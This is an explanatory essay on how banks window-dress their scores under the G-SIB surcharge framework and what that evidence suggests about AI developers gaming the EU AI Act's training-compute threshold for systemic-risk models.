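# Gaming AI designation thresholds: what bank window dressing shows

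## What are designation thresholds, and what counts as gaming one?

A designation threshold is a number above which a firm or an AI model comes under extra legal duties. Bank supervisors use one to identify global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, the banks whose failure could damage the world financial system. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses another to sort AI models by the amount of computation that went into training them. A company that expects to end up slightly above a threshold has a reason to get slightly below it instead. It games the threshold if it does this by changing what it measures or reports while the risk behind the duties stays about the same.

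### Why regulators draw a line

Supervisors cannot directly observe how much harm a bank's failure would do, and nobody can tell how dangerous a model is from its code. So regulators choose a measurable quantity that tends to rise with the danger. For AI models, they usually choose training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is an arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The count is a total, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares it to the distance a car has covered.

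The article argues for compute mostly on practical grounds. Every developer needs it to train a large model and can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can in principle check it afterwards. Training runs big enough to matter cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold doesn't cover universities and small companies. Compute also predicts performance, up to a point. A model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute increases, but its practical abilities can improve suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and then scores rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The article therefore treats a compute threshold as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of how dangerous they are.

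A fixed line also lets a company tell which side it is on, but the company's costs jump when it crosses the line. Suppose that being over the line costs a company F, however far over it is, and that each unit the company trims costs it c. A company that would otherwise land a distance d above the line saves money by trimming whenever c × d is less than F. Only companies just over the line therefore trim enough to get below it, which produces bunching, an unusual concentration of firms or models just below the cutoff.

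When c is lower, companies further above the threshold also have reason to get under it. A bank that shrinks for a few days gives up much less business than one that shrinks permanently, and a company that can get under the threshold by redrawing a boundary on paper may give up almost nothing.

### The bank rule

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, introduced the G-SIB framework after the 2008 financial crisis. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) describes the framework's yearly assessment, which covers banks with leverage exposures (broadly, everything they own or have committed to) above €200 billion. The Committee uses a sample built around the 75 largest banks to represent the global industry. Each bank reports 13 indicators in five categories, and each category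 makes up a fifth of the score.

| Category (20% each) | Indicators and their weights in the score |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, 20% |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims across borders, 10%; liabilities across borders, 10% |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system, liabilities within it, and securities outstanding, 6.67% each |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody, 6.67%; payments, 6.67%; underwriting, 3.33%; trading volume, 3.33% |
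| Complexity | Notional OTC derivatives, hard-to-value ("Level 3") assets, and trading and available-for-sale securities, 6.67% each |

Notional OTC derivatives are the face value of derivative contracts that banks negotiate privately, "over the counter".

The Committee calculates the bank's share of the global total for each indicator. The weighted average of the 13 shares, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), is the G-SIB score. A bank with exactly 2% of the total on every indicator would score 200. If a bank holds 6% of the world's notional OTC derivatives, that share of 600 basis points is multiplied by the indicator's weight of 0.0667 and adds about 40 points to its score. If the bank cuts its share to 5%, it loses about 7 points.

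A 7-point change matters only if it moves a bank across a threshold. A score of 130 makes a bank a G-SIB. Above that, the scale is divided into buckets 100 points wide, each with its own capital surcharge, which is extra loss-absorbing capital expressed as a percentage of risk-weighted assets (assets that count for more the riskier they are). Bucket 1 runs from 130 to 229 and carries a 1.0% surcharge, so a move from 180 to 187 doesn't change a bank's surcharge. The next three buckets carry 1.5%, 2.0% and 2.5%, and bucket 5, which starts at 530, carries 3.5%. Because the surcharge applies to all of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a bank with €1 trillion of them needs €5 billion more capital if its score rises from 229 to 230.

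A few indicators, such as payments, add up activity over the whole year, but most record what is on a bank's books on the last day of its financial year. Banks know that date well in advance, so a bank near a threshold can shrink its books for that day and restore them afterwards. This is called window dressing. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the usual year-end fall in notional OTC derivatives to the G-SIB rule. Because scores are shares of a total, a bank that cannot shrink its books in December gets a higher score when its rivals shrink theirs.

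With the Committee's approval, supervisors can respond to this by designating a bank that scores below 130 or by moving a bank into a higher bucket. The criteria for moving a bank down are stricter.

### The EU rule for AI models

The AI Act places duties on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models (or have them developed) and put them on the EU market. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. That is hard to measure, so legislators added a shortcut. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

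The provider must then notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the deadline as two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will, whichever is earlier, which is usually the second. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind providers but explain how the Commission will enforce the law. They call for providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, by which time providers have to reserve the hardware anyway. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the running total throughout the model's life.

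In its notification, a provider may include a rebuttal arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It may offer benchmark results or forecasts to show that the model does not match the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that would pose systemic risk without its safeguards stays in the class. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the model leaves the class, but the provider must return to the Commission if the facts change substantially.

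A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still face the extra duties if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that line. The Commission can make this designation on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the number of users, the size and quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. From six months after designation, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

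The two kinds of designation impose duties from different dates, which affects what a provider can gain by avoiding the threshold. If a model crosses the threshold and its provider doesn't notify the Commission, the duties apply from the day the model met the condition, whenever the Commission finds out, and the provider may be fined for not notifying. If a model really is below the threshold and the Commission designates it anyway, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision. A provider that stays just below the threshold can therefore gain some months without the extra duties, even if designation follows.

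The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The Office therefore already treats some providers as belonging to this class. That does not show that it has designated any particular model, since a model can also enter the class through its provider's own notification. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models,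 and press claims about individual designations need confirmation from the Commission.

### What goes into the total

Published estimates of "training compute" often cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. The EU total covers more. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives the Act's explanatory passage on this point, defines cumulative training compute to include the "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data (training data that a model produces) and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset). Compute used only to test the model does not count.

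For the pre-training part there is a well-known approximation, which the guidelines also give:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens (the words and pieces of words that the model reads). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula suits large "dense" language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters at a time, so using their full parameter count would overestimate the compute.

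For a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% under the threshold. The same model would reach the threshold with about 16.7 trillion tokens.

The remaining 10^24 FLOP has to cover everything else that counts. Generating text needs only the first two of the six operations, so a model of this size uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Generating 5 trillion tokens of private synthetic data with it would use up the whole margin. Discarding most of the text would not help, because the European Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to generate discarded samples. The margin is also smaller than the 30% error that the guidelines allow in a provider's estimate. Whether the provider of such a model has to notify the Commission may therefore depend as much on how it counts compute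 as on how it builds the model.

### Whether the line has moved, and where American states put theirs

The EU threshold dates from 2023, and governments have argued about it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. By April there was still no commitment to change it, although observers expected tens of models to pass it in the following months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

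Legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk systems, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold itself, without a new law, by adopting a delegated act.

It is less obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. One reason to raise it is that the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, and as those grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind them. But developers also learn to get the same capability from less compute, which favors lowering it.

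In the United States, the thresholds are set by state law and are higher than the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere, but President Trump revoked the order. In 2024, while the order was still in force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and counts later fine-tuning by the developer towards the total. The heavier duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, also uses 10^26. The 100-billion-parameter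 model in the example would be far below both states' thresholds.

### Four ways to end up below a line

A company isn't gaming a threshold if it gets under it by becoming smaller and staying smaller, even if its only aim is to escape the surcharge or the paperwork. A bank might sell part of its derivatives business for good, or a developer might settle for a less capable model. The risk falls along with the measured quantity, so there is less for the duty to address.

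Window dressing is different because it misleads, though it involves no lie. The bank's books really are smaller on the last day of the year, so its report is accurate, but the choice of day makes it misleading. In 2018 the Basel Committee called the practice "unacceptable" because it undermines the aims of the rules and can disrupt markets.

A company can also split or relabel its activity, moving some of it across a boundary in the rule without reducing the total even for a day. It might present one training effort as two models, each with its own total, or book part of the compute as research that does not count. Every figure it reports may be correct under some reading of the rule, so regulators have to address this mostly by defining what counts as one model and which compute belongs to it.

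False reporting takes less ingenuity, since the provider of a model over the threshold just reports a number below it. Preventing this requires checking the numbers rather than a better definition, and at present there is little checking. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. In practice the boundary between false and honest reporting is blurred, because a provider that always picks the lowest estimate it can defend is not quite lying.

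Honest efficiency gains fit none of these descriptions, and they are the hardest case for the definition of gaming. Suppose a developer finds a better training method and builds a model as capable as last year's with half the compute. Training compute falls below 10^25 FLOP while the risk stays the same, which appears to meet one part of the definition. It does not meet the other part, because the developer was not trying to avoid a duty. Compute is expensive, and the developer would have wanted the saving even without the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines are consistent with this view, since developers need not count compute used for exploratory research on more efficient training techniques towards a model's total.

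These gains can still weaken a compute threshold more than gaming does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms effectively double the compute budget about every nine months. If that pace holds for 27 months, a model that once needed 10^25 FLOP will need about 1.25 × 10^24, far below the threshold. Fines won't solve this problem because nobody has done anything wrong, but regulators can move the threshold or designate such models one by one.

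Outsiders can't easily tell why a company is below a threshold. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP may have run out of useful data or money, or may have stopped on legal advice to avoid designation. Banks present the same problem, because some of the year-end fall in their activity comes from customers who want to borrow less in December. A single company just under a threshold therefore proves very little. Comparing many companies gives better evidence, because it can show whether those near the threshold behave differently from those far from it, and whether the difference appeared only after the rule was introduced.

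## What do banks do near a cutoff and at the reporting date?

A G-SIB score depends mainly on a bank's books at year-end, but large banks report many of the same items every quarter, so researchers with access to the reports can compare December with September and March. They can also work out how far each bank was from the nearest cutoff, and so how much it had to gain from reporting smaller figures in December.

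### What a dip below the line is worth

A bank with €600 billion of risk-weighted assets needs another €3 billion of capital if its score rises from 229 to 230. It has to get that money from shareholders or retained profits instead of borrowing it, and shareholders usually expect a higher return than lenders. If we assume, for a sense of scale, that the difference is 5 cents a year per euro, the extra point costs the bank about €150 million a year.

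Suppose the same bank is heading for 234 points, 40 of which come from its 6% share of the world's notional OTC derivatives. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, found that these derivatives fell by 13.4% in the fourth quarter at the largest US banks, relative to smaller ones. A cut of that size would reduce the bank's share to about 5.2% and its score by about 5 points, to 229, if other banks' holdings did not change. The bank needs the lower figure on only one day, and the lower surcharge lasts at least a year.

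The real saving is probably larger, because derivatives also affect five other indicators. Naylor, Corrias and Welz point this out in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, a later summary of their 2024 study.

Banks can also cut derivatives at little cost, because a contract's face value, or notional amount, is a poor measure of what a bank could lose on it. Two banks that swap fixed for floating interest on €100 million never exchange the €100 million, only the difference in interest. Large dealers hold many contracts that nearly cancel out. A bank might pay a fixed rate on €100 million under one contract and receive the same rate on €90 million under another. If the other parties agree, it can replace both with a single contract for €10 million. Its notional amount falls from €190 million to €10 million, and its market risk stays the same. Traders call this compression, and Berry and colleagues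 think it explains most of the US fall. Compression is useful at any time of year, but a bank that delays it until December also gets a lower score.

### Seventy banks, before and after the surcharge

Naylor and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the G-SIB rule itself causes the December fall, because they have data from before the surcharge began in 2016. They used confidential quarterly figures that the Basel Committee collected from 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions, covering early 2010 to mid-2022, though the figures for euro area banks start only in 2014. The banks hold about 97% of the world's notional OTC derivatives, and 24 of them had been G-SIBs in at least one year.

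To measure window dressing, they compare a bank's derivatives at the end of the fourth quarter (Q4) with the quarter before (Q3) and the quarter after (Q1 of the next year):

Window dressing = 100 × [(Q3 − Q4) + (Q1 − Q4)] ÷ [½ × (Q3 + Q1)]

Using both neighboring quarters keeps ordinary growth out of the result. A bank whose derivatives grow steadily from €9 trillion to €10 trillion to €11 trillion gets −1 + 1, or zero. A bank whose derivatives fall from €10 trillion to €9 trillion and then return to €10 trillion gets (1 + 1) ÷ 10, or 20%.

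That second bank's books shrank by only 10%, though. The formula as printed adds two falls but divides by one average, which doubles the figure, while Naylor and colleagues read the result as a plain percentage fall. This doesn't affect comparisons between groups of banks, but it might affect the amounts in euros.

After 2016 the average bank scored 9% on this measure. The 36 banks with the largest trading businesses relative to their size averaged 14%. Some of these owe a national surcharge higher than their G-SIB surcharge, and since only the higher one counts, they gain nothing by lowering their G-SIB score. The other 17 banks averaged 18%. Ten of those 17 typically sat just below a cutoff, and they averaged 22%. Those ten held nearly half of the world's derivatives.

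The banks with the most to gain shrank the most, but they might also differ from the rest in some other way that makes them shrink in December. A difference-in-differences design helps to rule this out. The researchers compared 15 "just below" banks, whose scores were within 40 points below a cutoff at least half the time, with the other 55. They measured how much each group's behavior changed once the surcharge came in, and subtracted one change from the other. This removes the effects of holidays, tax planning and anything else that affects all banks every December.

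Before the surcharge, both groups scored about 5% for window dressing. Afterwards, the 55 other banks changed little, while the 15 just-below banks rose to more than 20% in 2019 and were still near 15% in 2020 and 2021. After controlling for size, capital, business type, country and which surcharge applies, the just-below banks increased their window dressing by 8 percentage points more than the others. The margin of error is wide, at roughly 6 points either way, but the range excludes zero. For the 23 banks with more than €800 billion in assets, the difference is 11 points in the results table but 13 in the text.

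A cause other than the G-SIB rule would have to make banks shrink in December, affect mainly those just below a cutoff, and start at about the same time as the surcharge. Other post-crisis rules started around then, but it is hard to see why they would affect banks with a G-SIB score of 215 more than banks with a score of 180.

Year by year, the gap between the two groups was not statistically significant from 2011 to 2015, but it was in 2017, 2018 and 2019. In 2020 and 2021 it was about 5 points and no longer significant. Naylor and colleagues suggest that this is because the study keeps each bank in the same group for the whole period, even if its score changes. Sixteen banks were just below a cutoff at the end of 2017, but only seven were at the end of 2021. If some banks in the just-below group had no reason to window-dress in a given year, the estimate for that year understates how much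 the others did.

The study measures each bank's distance from a cutoff using year-end scores, which window dressing itself lowers. A bank that lowers its score sharply every December will tend to land just below a cutoff for that reason, so the grouping is not quite as random as the study's argument requires. Even so, the just-below banks behaved like the others before the surcharge and differently afterwards, and this selection problem doesn't easily explain that timing.

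The 15 banks held €351 trillion of derivatives in mid-2022. Eight percent of that is €28 trillion, rounded in the study to €30 trillion, which is about 5% of the global total of €632 trillion and about half of the year-end fall. If the formula doubles the fall, the figure should be nearer €14 trillion. But three simpler measures, which compare December only with earlier quarters and don't double the fall, gave effects of 6, 6 and 8 percentage points, or €21 trillion to €28 trillion. In a later summary, Naylor and colleagues put the effect at 3% to 5% of the global total, which fits that range. The estimate that the rule accounts for about half of the fall is more reliable than the euro amount, because any doubling would affect the rule's part and the total fall equally.

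The missing contracts do not seem to have moved to other banks. If they had, the 55 comparison banks should have shrunk less at year-end after 2016 than before, but they did not.

### Why banks just above a cutoff do less

A bank at 235 can save as much capital by losing 6 points as a bank heading from 229 to 235 can by staying put. One might expect equal effort on both sides of the line, but the heavy window dressing clusters just below it. The effect in the study by Naylor and colleagues fades when the group near a cutoff takes in banks above it:

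| Banks counted as near a cutoff | Extra window dressing after 2016 |
|---|---|
| Up to 40 points below | 8 percentage points |
| Up to 30 points below | 12 percentage points |
| 25 points below to 5 above | 8 percentage points |
| 25 points below to 25 above | 4 percentage points, not significant |
| 20 points below to 15 above | 0 percentage points |

The study describes its results as robust to most of these definitions, which is generous because two of the five show no clear effect. Still, the pattern makes sense if banks above the line mostly don't try to get below it.

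Banks above the cutoff may not try to get below it because they expect to fail. Supervisors can overrule a score, so they may put a bank that suddenly drops out of the higher bucket back in it, and the bank would have given up December business for nothing. A bank just below the cutoff can't count on supervisors to keep it there if its score drifts over, because the criteria for moving a bank down are stricter. Naylor and colleagues suggest this explanation but do not test it. The selection problem suggests a simpler one, that banks above the cutoff that cut enough drop below it and are no longer counted among the banks above.

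Banks that window-dress heavily also seem to leave a margin below the cutoff. A bank can't know its score in advance, because the score depends on exchange rates and on what every other large bank does in the same week. Aiming for exactly 229, the last point below a G-SIB cutoff, would be too risky, so the bunching is spread over tens of points.

### Repos, day by day

Banks can shrink their repos even faster than their derivatives. A repo, or repurchase agreement, is a short-term secured loan in which a bank sells a security and agrees to buy it back, often the next day. Repos count towards several indicators in the G-SIB score, including total exposures and cross-border liabilities, though they have no indicator of their own.

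The evidence on repos from Naylor and colleagues is weak. Total repos fall sharply at year-end, by around €100 billion in some jurisdictions, and the just-below banks increased their window dressing by an estimated 13 points relative to the others. But that estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level when the sample contains only larger banks. In the raw data, the comparison banks cut their repos by more than the just-below banks, both before and after 2016. Naylor and colleagues suspect that quarterly data are too coarse for such a fast market. Repos are also so easy to wind down that banks far from any cutoff may window-dress them too.

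*Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, by Bassi, Behn and colleagues, uses daily records of individual trades by 36 large euro area banks from September 2016 to June 2021. The repos on these banks' balance sheets fell by about 12.5%, or €66 billion, before the end of an ordinary quarter and by up to 25%, or €132 billion, before the end of the year. They fell at every quarter-end in the period.

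The timing is the strongest evidence that the banks caused the drop in repos. A one-week repo that starts six trading days before the reporting date ends too early to appear in the report, while one that starts four days before is included. Two-week repos began to fall ten or eleven trading days before the date, one-week repos five or six days before, and overnight repos only in the last two days. Customers' holiday habits are unlikely to produce that pattern. Interest rates on repos fell at the same time, which also suggests that the banks were cutting back. If the lenders had pulled back, borrowers would have had to pay more for the remaining cash.

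Most of the year-end fall in repos probably has causes other than the G-SIB rule. Repos also fall at the end of March, June and September, when balances do not affect the G-SIB score. The more likely reason at those dates is the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures without weighting them for risk. Consistent with this, banks with low leverage ratios cut their repos more. G-SIBs cut €2.7 billion more than other banks at an ordinary quarter-end, and this gap widens by €4.9 billion at year-end. The G-SIB rule could explain only that widening, though bank levies and other charges also depend on year-end figures, and the data start too late for a comparison with the years before the surcharge.

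In an earlier version of their work, Bassi and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing G-SIBs close to a cutoff with those further away. As Naylor and colleagues describe it, in the last four days of the year the G-SIBs close to a cutoff cut the repos that would appear on the balance sheet and kept up those that would not. The G-SIBs further away kept up both. The test is elegant, but each group had only three banks.

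### Banks that avoided a higher surcharge

Shrinking in December matters to supervisors mainly if it changes which banks they designate or how much capital those banks hold. Official scores are annual, so to test for either effect, researchers must reconstruct the scores for the other quarters from supervisory data.

Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018) estimated quarterly scores for about 100 euro area banks from 2014 to 2017 in *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* In the fourth quarter, the estimated score fell by 2.3 points at ordinary banks and by 11.6 points more than that at the eight G-SIBs. Among banks that must report their indicators, the fall was larger for those whose previous score was within 20 or 30 points of a cutoff. The study grouped banks above and below the cutoff together, so it can't confirm that banks above it do less window dressing than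 those below. It also found that G-SIB scores dipped every December and drifted down over the years. The gradual decline is what the rule was supposed to achieve.

Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, extended the exercise to 166 banks across the EU, up to early 2020. The G-SIBs' scores fell by nearly 20 points on average at year-end, and some fell by more than 70. They also compared each bank's reported December score with its estimated scores in the quarters on either side. Without the year-end fall, up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements, three by joining the G-SIB list and ten by moving to a higher bucket. The 13 banks saved about €31 billion of capital a year in total, equal to 0.6% of their risk-weighted assets. Six G-SIBs dropped into a lower bucket at every year-end from 2015 to 2019 and moved back up afterwards.

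Garcia and colleagues count between seven and ten cutoff crossings by banks a year, nearly all by G-SIBs, which is more than chance would produce. If scores were spread evenly across buckets 100 points wide, an average fall of 20 points would take about one G-SIB in five across a cutoff, or two or three of the 13 in the sample.

Some of the excess may come from the method, which compares estimated scores for September and March with official ones for December. Using estimates for all three reduces the number of banks from 13 to nine. The count also depends on what banks outside the EU did, since the researchers could see the global totals only at year-end. In one scenario, those totals drop by 15% every December because banks elsewhere are window-dressing too. The number of EU banks with a lower surcharge is then 11 with the official December scores and five with the estimated ones. Even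 if the totals drop by 25%, three G-SIBs still end up in a lower bucket than they otherwise would. The "up to 13" figure is therefore an upper limit, but no version of the exercise brings the number down to zero.

The EU banks made their largest cuts in lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, which banks can reduce quickly, and their next largest in notional derivatives. G-SIBs with little capital to spare shrank the most. Those in the bottom quarter of the sample on both main capital ratios lost about 37 points more than other G-SIBs.

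Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that taxes, contributions to deposit insurance and customers winding down their own positions could all make a bank smaller in December. A bank that shrinks for these reasons still gets an undeserved discount on its surcharge, so the motive doesn't affect how accurate the scores are. But it does determine whether the bank was gaming the rule, and the study by Garcia and colleagues is weaker on that question than the one by Naylor and colleagues. The Garcia data begin only about a year before the surcharge, and the main estimates compare G-SIBs with other banks, which are a very different kind of business.

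A more recent study from Germany's central bank, *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* (Pliszka and Schlam, 2025), followed large international banks for eight years and reached much the same result. G-SIBs cut their exposures about twice as much as other banks at year-end, then rebuilt them about twice as much at the start of the new year. A bank that was really shrinking would not show this rebound. *How the design of own funds requirements can influence banks' behaviour* (Pliszka and Schlam, 2024) lists the exposures examined, which include total assets, debt securities and hard-to-value assets as well as derivatives. The effect was strongest at G-SIBs near a cutoff, on either side, and at those that already had a high surcharge.

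### The American banks' objection

The evidence from the United States is narrower. Berry and colleagues compared the eight American G-SIBs with 20 smaller banks and looked for a fourth-quarter fall in 13 indicators. Only the 13.4% fall in derivatives was statistically significant. Total exposures fell by 0.8% in the Federal Reserve's data for the study, a change indistinguishable from zero. Underwriting and cross-border liabilities each fell by almost 6%, but with only eight G-SIBs, a fall of that size could be noise.

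The contrast with Europe may be partly due to reporting, since American banks already calculate their leverage exposures from daily figures. It also fits the cost argument, because compression lets a bank reduce notional amounts without changing its market risk, and few other indicators can be lowered as easily.

Banks began reporting these indicators quarterly only in 2016, so the 13.4% figure can't show whether the dip existed before the surcharge. For interest-rate derivatives, which make up most of the total, Berry and colleagues had a different source going back to 1996. In the years after the surcharge began, the G-SIBs' interest-rate swaps fell by an extra 10.4% in the fourth quarter relative to other banks, and their forward contracts by an extra 24.3%, while options hardly moved.

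The eight American G-SIBs dispute that any of this is window dressing. When regulators proposed measuring the indicators daily, the banks' trade association, the Financial Services Forum, plotted the change in total score between the third and fourth quarters for each of the 37 US banks that report one, from 2018 to 2023. Scores rose in some cases and fell in others, among both G-SIBs and smaller banks. The Forum argues that the smaller banks have no reason to manage their scores because they are nowhere near the G-SIB cutoff, so whatever makes their scores fall in December probably affects the G-SIBs too. It mentions tax planning, year-end accounting and the renewal of customer contracts as possible causes.

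Year-end falls also have innocent causes, and Naylor and colleagues attribute only about half of the fall in derivatives to the G-SIB rule. All of these studies infer banks' intentions from which banks shrink and when, rather than observing them directly.

But the Forum's test could easily miss the behavior it is meant to detect. In the example of the bank heading for 234 points, a 13.4% cut in derivatives lowers the score by 5 points, or about 2%. Total scores move by that much for many reasons, so the cut would be hard to see on a chart of 37 banks, even though it saves the bank €3 billion of capital. The Forum also treats all G-SIBs as if they had the same incentive. A bank in the middle of a bucket has little reason to shrink, so a rise in its December score doesn't show how a bank 5 points from a cutoff behaves. And because the Forum's figures begin in 2018, they can't show whether anything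 changed when the surcharge began.

The Financial Services Forum also complains that the regulators' research ignored other causes of year-end changes. This is hard to reconcile with the 70-bank study, in which the comparison banks go through the same tax year and holidays. A seasonal cause could produce the study's result only if it affected banks just below a cutoff more than their peers, and only from about 2016. The case is weaker for American banks alone, since there are only eight of them and the effect shows up clearly in just one indicator. A reader who looked only at total US scores could reasonably side with the Forum, but the global evidence on derivatives is much harder to explain by other causes.

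### Staying small for years

All of these cuts reverse within weeks, but banks near another set of American cutoffs have limited their size for much longer. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform after the financial crisis, imposed extra rules on banks with total assets above $10 billion, and more on those above $50 billion. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, banks above $50 billion faced stricter capital and liquidity requirements and stress tests, and had to write "living wills", plans for how to wind them down if they failed. More requirements began at $250 billion. The post mentions anecdotes about banks hovering below the $50 billion and $250 billion cutoffs.

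In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and lending more slowly than other banks and charged higher interest rates. This is consistent with banks that have limited room to grow favoring their most profitable loans. The paper also included an event study, which uses share price changes around news to infer investors' expectations. It suggested that the rules would be more costly for banks above the thresholds, which gave those below a reason to stay there.

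Few banks seem to have planned to stay small. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2022) found that banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion in assets and faster as they crossed it. They slowed mainly by taking in deposits less quickly, and sped up by buying other banks. This makes sense if most of the cost of being over the line is fixed. A bank with $10.1 billion of assets gets almost nothing in return for the extra rules, while one that jumps to $14 billion can spread the cost over a lot of new business.

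Economists can use this behavior to estimate what a rule costs banks. A bank that stops just under $10 billion when it would otherwise have grown to $11 billion gives up the profit on $1 billion of assets, so avoiding the rules must be worth at least that much to it. The larger such banks would otherwise have grown, the more the rules must cost them. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, applied this idea in a model of the Dodd-Frank cutoffs. The costs it implied were substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates.

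A bank that keeps its assets at $9.8 billion all year isn't gaming the cutoff, and measuring them every day instead of once a year would make no difference. Limiting its size still has drawbacks, including for some borrowers, who pay more or have to look for a loan elsewhere.

Banks are also less likely to stay just below a threshold when crossing it adds fewer requirements. In 2019 US regulators replaced the single category for banks above $50 billion with four categories, each adding fewer requirements than the old threshold had. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, studied the years from 2016 to 2023 and found that this change reduced bunching just below the thresholds.

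## How much of the bank evidence carries over to AI training thresholds?

Banks that keep their assets under $10 billion for years are a better guide to AI developers' behavior than banks that shrink every December. A bank can lower its G-SIB score for a day because most of the score depends on what is on its books that day. Training compute only accumulates, so a developer that has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on a model can't bring the total back under 10^25.

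### The two rules compared

| Feature | G-SIB score | EU compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What regulators count | Mostly balances on the last day of the financial year | The compute that has gone into a model so far |
| Can the figure fall? | Yes, and the bank can rebuild it in January | No |
| Yardstick | The bank's share of a global total | A fixed number |
| What crosses the line | A whole bank, which supervisors reassess every year | A single model |
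| When the company knows the result | After year-end, once its rivals have reported too | Usually before training starts |
| Data for researchers | 70 banks, up to 50 quarters | A few dozen models, many with undisclosed compute |

Window dressing costs a bank little because it gets its business back in January. AI training has no counterpart to shrinking for a day. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP has to sell the weaker model for as long as that model is on the market, and if it resumes training before release, the extra compute counts toward the same total.

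Compression is a closer parallel to AI training, since it lowers a dealer's notional amount but not its market risk. Similarly, a developer can sometimes get the same capabilities from less compute, for example by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation).

A bank that trades repos can also decide as late as the last week of December. A developer has to decide while it is planning the run, because it must notify the Commission soon after it knows the model will cross the threshold. If a developer plans for 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and changes its mind halfway through the run, its notification is already due. The Commission would then know about the model and could designate it anyway.

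A bank's G-SIB score is measured relative to other banks, so a bank near a cutoff needs a margin of many points in case its rivals shrink more than it does. A developer can aim much closer to a training threshold because its compute total depends only on its own training. Any bunching of models should therefore be tighter than that of banks.

The fixed number also affects which companies are near the line. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run in its 2026 summary, for xAI's Grok 4, is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 50 times the EU threshold of 10^25, or almost two and a half years of growth at that pace. The leading developers' biggest models are now far above the threshold. A growing bank, by contrast, meets a new cutoff every 100 points, so even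 the largest banks can be close to one.

The EU rule also applies to each model separately. A developer with one model over the threshold has already hired evaluators and set up security and incident reporting, so keeping its next model below the threshold saves only the extra work for that model.

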